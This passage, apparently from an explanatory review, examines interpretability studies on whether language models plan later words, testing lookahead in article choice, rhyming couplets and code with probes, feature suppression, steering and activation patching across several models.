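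In a second game, the models played a patient with a hidden illness. They passed in 2% to 26% of cases, and in 16% to 82% when their private reasoning was kept. A written record makes commitment possible, but the model still has to use it properly.

Huang and colleagues found the same benefit from writing things down. They told models to think of four numbers and rearrange them mentally in a series of steps, after which two particular numbers should match. Three versions of GPT-4o got a match in fewer than 3% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, got a match in all 150 trials.

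The choice in all these games is arbitrary, but the accountant prompt strongly favours one noun, so questions with a single correct answer are a closer comparison.

### When a verdict becomes stable

Zhang and colleagues used such questions to measure when an answer settles. In their main task, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers is even. It filled in a form with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues calculated

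$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

where each probability is the total for a fixed set of ways to word that verdict, placed directly after the text so far. In effect, $\delta$ measures which verdict the model would favour if it had to skip the rest of the form. A value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability that the two verdicts share.

They count the model as committed from the first token at which $\delta$ favours the eventual verdict by at least 2, provided the favoured verdict doesn't change again. The lead is the number of tokens from that token to the verdict. Unlike a repeated deterministic answer, this measure can distinguish a strong preference from a slight one.

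| Task | Average lead, main experiment | Average lead, stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? (three wordings) | 17 to 20 tokens | 3.5 to 4.7 tokens |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31 tokens | 13.7 tokens |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference often stabilises before the answer is visible, and that the length of this lead depends on the form. But in the first task, the form reveals the answer before the verdict. Once the model has written "even", the verdict has to be "yes", and "even" comes roughly three or four tokens earlier. If the rerun kept the same order of lines, a model whose preference settled only once the answer was in the text would show about the same lead on this task.

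Measuring the lead in hindsight may also lengthen its average in the main experiment. In the first task, $\delta$ strongly favoured one verdict almost from the first token, but this early verdict matched the final one only about half the time. When it happened to match and never changed, the lead was very long by definition. The median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, which means it began roughly where the total appears.

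The task of comparing two sums gives better evidence. The verdict the model favoured early on matched its final verdict in 95% of cases, and this preference became stable on average about five or six tokens into the answer, before most of the written arithmetic. The model seems to have had a usable estimate of the answer from the question alone.

In eight of the ten comparisons that the model got wrong, $\delta$ also stabilised on the wrong verdict, an average of 19 tokens before the model wrote it. So $\delta$ tracks the verdict the model will write, whether or not it is correct.

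Zhang and colleagues then tried to change the verdict by steering the hidden state along directions that predict $\delta$. At the greatest steering strength, $\delta$ moved the intended way at 68% of positions, but only by 0.115 on average. The typical distance from a tie was 2.58, so the favoured verdict changed at fewer than 2% of positions, and none of the final answers changed. The shift in $\delta$ was far too small to test whether the model had committed to a verdict. The hidden state they steered may also reflect the preference without contributing much to the answer. Zhang and colleagues claim only that $\delta$ is locally sensitive to steering.

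The same measure would work for nouns. In the invented example, "accountant" is six times as probable as "auditor" after "an", so $\delta$ is 1.8. This is below the threshold of 2, so the model would still not be committed to "accountant" after writing the article.

### What commitment and knowledge could mean here

These tests don't all measure the same thing, because "commitment" can refer to a stored item, a stable disposition or something that guides action.

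A person who hosts Hangman and writes "planet" on a piece of paper has a stored item. The models that Baldelli and colleagues studied also had one when those models kept their private reasoning. Even without such a record, a model's hidden states can store an item by representing a word the text is leading to, such as "accountant". But representing a word is not enough to commit the model to it. If the hidden state at "is" represents both "accountant" and "auditor", the model is committed to neither.

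A model is disposed to write "accountant" if it would keep writing that word across repeated samples, even with a different article or slightly different wording. Repeated sampling tests for this, and so does $\delta$, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to a "revealed continuation preference". But a disposition doesn't require a stored word, and it can exist before the model computes anything. A model that counts 0, 2, 4 is disposed to write 8 after 6, even if nothing in its hidden state represents 8 yet.

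If commitment means guiding action, the representation of a later word has to affect what the model writes before that word. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning includes this requirement, and the "accountant" features that raise the probability of "an" largely meet it. But several nouns can influence the choice of article at once. Commitment to "accountant" would also require the alternatives to stop affecting that choice, so that deleting the "auditor" features no longer changed the probability of "an".

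The choice affects whether one can say that the model "knew" the word before writing it. "Knew" could mean that the model knew a fact about the world, that people who handle financial records are accountants. The model may well use that fact before writing the article, and it can do so without having settled on a noun. "Knew" could also mean that the model knew it was about to write "accountant". But knowledge is normally of something true, and as long as the program may still draw "auditor", it isn't yet true that "accountant" will come next.

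If the word is fixed, the stored-item reading comes closest to the everyday idea of having a word in mind. On the dispositional reading, "knowing" the word means being able to produce it reliably, as people know their phone number even when they aren't thinking about it. The model can do this with every predictable word, so this reading doesn't explain why it wrote "an". The action-guiding reading does explain "an", but this kind of knowledge comes in degrees, and the model could have it about both "accountant" and "auditor" at once.

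Published philosophical work mostly addresses the broader question of when to use such words for language models at all. Shanahan and colleagues warn that "knows", taken too literally, exaggerates how similar these systems are to people. They prefer to say that a chat model plays a character. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the character has thought of an object, although the model hasn't selected one. In a footnote to a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan remarks that this framing lets people use human terms "with a degree of impunity". The same paper cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more permissive theory of intentional systems, which allows people to ascribe beliefs to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well.

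Under Dennett's approach, a model that reliably writes "accountant" could count as knowing the word, whatever its hidden states contain, while under Shanahan's the knowledge belongs to the character the model plays. Neither use of "knew" implies that a representation of "accountant" helped to produce "an", so anyone making that causal claim should state it directly and support it with an intervention.

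## Testing for lookahead over longer distances

The choice between "a" and "an" tests lookahead over one word, while a rhyming couplet tests it over a whole line. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. The model is free to choose the words before it, as long as the rhyming word makes sense after them. A line that begins "His hunger was like a starving" can end in "rabbit", but "habit" would make little sense there. If a model represents the last word when it starts the line, that representation can influence many word choices along the way.

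Rhyme also has a disadvantage as a test, because the first line of a couplet already contains the sound that the second line needs. A model can carry that sound forward, or look it up again at any point, without representing any later word. By contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" does not contain the sound of "accountant".

### Improvisation as the rival account

A model that improvises writes a second line that suits the topic and the grammar. It looks back at the first line's last word only when the second line is about to end, and then chooses a word that rhymes and fits. This is the verse equivalent of the retrieval explanation, because no later word influences the earlier part of the line.

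Rhyming well is not evidence against improvisation. Suppose that the line so far leaves $n$ sensible last words, and that each has an independent 5% chance of rhyming with the first line. The chance that at least one of them rhymes is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

With these invented numbers, an improvising model could find a rhyme 64% of the time if 20 words fit and 92% of the time if 50 fit.

Only some interventions can separate the two accounts. Changing the hidden state at the first line's last word should change the rhyme under either account, because it changes which word the second line has to rhyme with. Changing a representation of one particular later word is more informative, as is checking whether the middle of the second line suits the new ending. If the model plans, it should write a different middle for a different last word, whereas if it improvises, the middle should suit other rhymes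 equally well.

### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the experiment that the later studies respond to. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model chose the most probable token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers, who had expected to find improvisation, used transcoder features to trace what had led to "rabbit". They found important parts of the circuit at the newline, the token that ends the first line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the second line.

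To test whether the position mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected one for "green" from another poem, at a single token each time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They helped produce "like" by activating features that respond before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. "Rabbit" influenced "like" much as "accountant" influences "an", but from several words further away.

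In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The new ending often broke the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected feature therefore can't represent only the sound needed to rhyme with the first line. It may represent a meaning as well as a word, since one "rabbit" injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare".

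The 70% result shows that Haiku can use such a representation but doesn't measure how often it forms one. The researchers found features for the coming rhyme word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. The detailed results from suppressing already active features come from only a few examples. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same model because Anthropic hasn't released its weights.

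### Whether the middle of the line fits the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in Qwen-3. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Including pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", raised the figure to about 80%.

The circuits in the larger models looked mostly like improvisation, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the first line's rhyme sound then became active in the second line and stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word.

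Hanna and Ameisen next suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed too. To test whether the changed words led to the new rhyme better than the original ones, they removed the last word from the original and steered second lines and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each case. If the changed words had made the new rhyme easier to reach, the model should have produced it more often after those words.

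Hanna and Ameisen also let the model finish the steered lines with steering turned off. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so that rhyme was still possible after the steered words. The model used the original rhyme near 100% of the time after the original words, but this is almost automatic because they had kept only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features during simple children's stories, the models often wrote the word. Larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Still, few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the context to it. A stored phrase could explain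 "in the night", but is a less natural explanation for "had a recurring dream".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They gave 23 models first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and had them write second lines. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". With the first line gone, only the remaining words could provide clues to the rhyme. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

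A shared topic could explain part of this. First lines ending in "night" are often about the night, and a second line about stars may end in "light" even without lookahead. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate from how often a rhyme family appeared after lines written for other families, which doesn't remove the effect of topic.

Their steering experiment deals with this better. They kept the first line but added a vector at its end that pushed the model towards another rhyme family. They then deleted the first line and the last word of each steered couplet and had the models supply the missing last word. The models chose a word from the new family nearly as often as they had chosen one from the original family without steering. The first line's text hadn't changed, so its topic can't explain the result, though the vector might still carry some topic.

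In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word on, and "bathed in a golden" clearly suits "light" better than "sing".

The two tests probably disagree in part because they measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. Strong steering towards the new rhyme could hide a modest contribution from the words just before the last one. Maar and colleagues removed everything except those words, so their test is more sensitive to that contribution. It is also easier to pass, because a model that first takes the rhyme into account two words before the end can choose a helpful "in the". Repeating the deletion test with the last two,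 three and four words removed would show how far back the preparation goes.

Maar and colleagues' study of the internals of Gemma 2 9B suggests that lookahead often begins late. They found two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line. In four couplets, copying the steered outputs of these heads into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the next token substantially only at certain positions, usually towards the end of the second line. This resembles the circuit in Qwen-3. In both models, the rhyme seems to influence the last few words more than the whole line, so the difference between "planning" and "improvisation" may partly be how early the rhyme begins to influence the line.

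### What the models keep at the line break

In Haiku, the newline was the only position where the intervention worked. Ma and Rui tested whether models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families also use the newline. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the upcoming rhyme word from hidden states at different positions. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the newline on average, a distance at which such probes fail on ordinary text.

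In the largest model of each family, the rhyme word was much easier to read at the newline than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was too small to distinguish from zero. The model may never use the rhyme information at the newline, so Ma and Rui also ran an intervention.

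They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The words in each pair were close in meaning, so the topic stayed nearly constant. They then copied a hidden state from one run into the other and counted how often the resulting second line rhymed with the word from the prompt that the state came from. The table shows the results of copying the hidden states of all layers at once.

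| Model | Copying at the first line's last word | Copying at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used what it had stored at the newline. When Ma and Rui copied one layer at a time, the effect at the last word fell sharply around layer 30 while the effect at the newline rose. The newline effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, and their rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern in the largest models.

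The rhyme information reached the newline mainly through five attention heads. Ma and Rui replaced these heads' outputs at the newline with the ones they would have produced if only the first line's last word were different. The second line then rhymed with the new word 57% of the time, about 90% of the peak effect. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Ma and Rui call the newline in Gemma-3-27B a planning site. Their experiment shows that the model stores something at the newline that determines the rhyme, but not that it stores a later word. The strongest of the five heads attend almost entirely to the first line's last word, so they may copy that word's sound to the newline. The model could then look up the sound when the second line is about to end. That would still be improvisation, with the sound stored one or two tokens after the word it came from. In Haiku,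 by contrast, researchers changed the ending by injecting "green", a particular word that didn't rhyme.

The prompts also limit what the experiment can show about the middle of the line, because each already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme. After copying "fear" over "fright", the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". This ending fits the new rhyme, but it could come from a plan formed at the newline or from a choice made when the model reached the last word.

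Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. This is good evidence that models keep rhyme information there, but a model that improvises would also need that information.

### Two verdicts on Gemma 2 2B

Studies of Gemma 2 2B have reached apparently opposite conclusions. Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version the carrot couplet, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked every token before "habit" for features that met both of their criteria, encoding the later word and influencing the words before it, and found none. The circuit that produced "habit" contained features for sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" affected the output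 only at the last step. They concluded that the model had improvised.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, reported a "planning site" and "irrevocable commitment" in the base version of the same model. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose last line broke off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around", one token at a time. Intervening at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while intervening at any other token barely changed it.

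The prompt stopped just before the rhyme word, so the effect appeared at the position where the model chooses that word. An effect found only there counts as improvisation under Nainani and colleagues' definition. Jacopin corrected the term in a note added in July 2026, explaining that the first version had used "planning site" for the prompt's final token, whereas Haiku's planning site was the newline.

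Jacopin also uses "irrevocable commitment" in a different sense, for a decision that an early layer makes and no later layer reverses while the model computes a single token. In one test, injecting a contradictory feature in the last layers did not change the output, even at twice the original strength. This doesn't show that the model had fixed a word several tokens in advance, or that it would write the same word in repeated runs. The two conclusions are therefore compatible, since the model may choose "habit" only at the last step, without its later layers reversing that choice.

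*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) weakens the original result and tests the newline directly. The features that Jacopin had suppressed and injected were not active at the final token, so suppressing them removed nothing that the model was using. Injecting "around" mostly pushed that word into the output. Random features also affected their own words most at the final token, although this effect was far smaller. An intervention just before the output will usually look most effective, whatever the model does earlier.

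Jacopin then ended the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write the whole last line, and injected the feature there. This had a strong effect on the next word but not on the rhyme. In 703 of 720 lines, Gemma 2 2B wrote the injected word first, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, and all 38 already contained the injected word.

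Jacopin also ran an experiment without features, which answers the objection that these features were the wrong ones because they had been selected for promoting a word directly. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied the newline's hidden state from one to the other in every layer. The last line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying. The difference is not statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. Ma and Rui's nearly identical intervention had redirected 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B.

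The hidden states at the newline differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme that the model didn't use for the ending. This result supports improvisation in Gemma 2 2B, although the model rhymed in only about three lines in ten, which makes it a weak example of either mechanism. Jacopin leaves open whether larger models work differently.

Jacopin also questions comparisons between models in Maar and colleagues' steering experiments. They multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. A longer vector isn't necessarily a stronger intervention, because hidden states can also differ in size between models. But in Jacopin's replication, steering lowered the rhyme rate in one Llama model from 60% to 30% and raised it in Gemma 2 2B, which is a reason not to rank models by how well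 they respond to steering.

### Program code

Writing code can require preparation over several tokens, with no rhyme to look back to. Nainani and colleagues selected 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B solves. By their criteria, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 received neither label, in some cases because suppressing features turned the output into nonsense, so the counts aren't an estimate of how often the model plans.

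In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs by their second element. After the name of the list, it wrote a comma and then a sorting rule containing the number 1, Python's index for the second element. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed features for "1" before the model wrote the comma, it closed the bracket instead and never wrote the rule. The comma depended on a representation of the "1" that came later, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

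Another example is less convincing. The task was to compute the n-th tetrahedral number, and the correct formula contains a 2. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for that 2 back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" seems to come before "tetrahedral number" in the prompt. If so, the hidden state at "find" cannot contain a plan for this formula, because the model has not yet read what it has to compute. Suppressing a feature at "find" changed the code, but a feature can affect a later token without being a plan for it.

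The base version of the model solved all of the 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction training helps a model select among plans it can already form. The planning tasks may also be harder, and the researchers had chosen only tasks that the instruction-trained version could solve.

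### The carrot couplet in a newer Claude model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more capable model than Haiku. They trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that description. The description of the hidden state at the newline mentioned a rabbit, a habit and carrots.

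The description is weak evidence by itself. It also contained invented lines of verse, and the describing model could have inferred "rabbit" from the carrot and the sound of "grab it", just as a probe can infer "accountant" from a description of the job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used it to design an intervention. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the text. If $\Delta$ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they replaced the hidden state $h$ at the newline with

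$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At 0.5 or above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is evidence that the newline influences the last word in Opus 4.6 as well, but it is weaker evidence that the last word shapes the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", which differs from the original only in its last two words. The edit also introduced cheese, so the vector may have changed the topic as well as the ending.

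Opus 4.6 didn't change its ending when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the newline's hidden state with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference. The same replacement in Haiku, made at the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". They suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction was inaccurate. The result is positive but partial, and it comes from a single couplet.

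### What each test supports

The table gives the narrowest conclusion each result supports. "Rhyme" means a sound the first line already contains, and "later word" means a particular word the model has not yet written.

| Study | Model | Test | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress or inject word features at the newline | Ending and middle change; injected word ends the line in 70% of cases | A later word can shape the line; how often it does is unknown |
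| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Steer rhyme features, then test the fit of the middle | About 40% take the new rhyme; the middle fits it no better | The models carry the rhyme forward but prepare for it little |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Delete the first line and supply a new last word | Original rhyme more often than chance in every model | Some words before the end favour the rhyme; distance unknown |
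| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Copy hidden states at the newline | 63% take the new rhyme at the peak in Gemma-3-27B; near zero in the others | One model uses rhyme information stored at the newline |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppress features for later tokens | No planning in the carrot couplet; 13 of 60 code tasks labelled planning | Improvisation in one couplet; lookahead in some code |
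| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Copy the newline's hidden state | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 normally | The newline has little or no influence on the rhyme |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Steer with an edited description | About half succeed in one couplet | The newline influences the last word |

Model size explains some of the pattern. The clearest effects at the newline are in Claude models and Gemma-3-27B, and Hanna and Ameisen's results improve with size. But Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B and showed almost no effect there, so training or architecture must matter too. Nobody has yet identified the relevant difference.

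### Whether the last word is fixed at the line break

Even in Haiku, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write "habit" instead. After its hidden state was edited, Opus 4.6 wrote "mouse" and "house" about equally often. Both results fit a model that gives weight to several candidate words better than one that commits to a single word.

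The words in between can then settle the ending, as "an" does for the noun. After "His hunger was", the model can continue with "like a starving rabbit" or "a powerful habit". Once the program has sampled "like", "habit" becomes a poor ending, although both "rabbit" and "habit" were available at the newline. Running the repeated-sampling test at the newline and after each word of the second line would show where the ending becomes settled.
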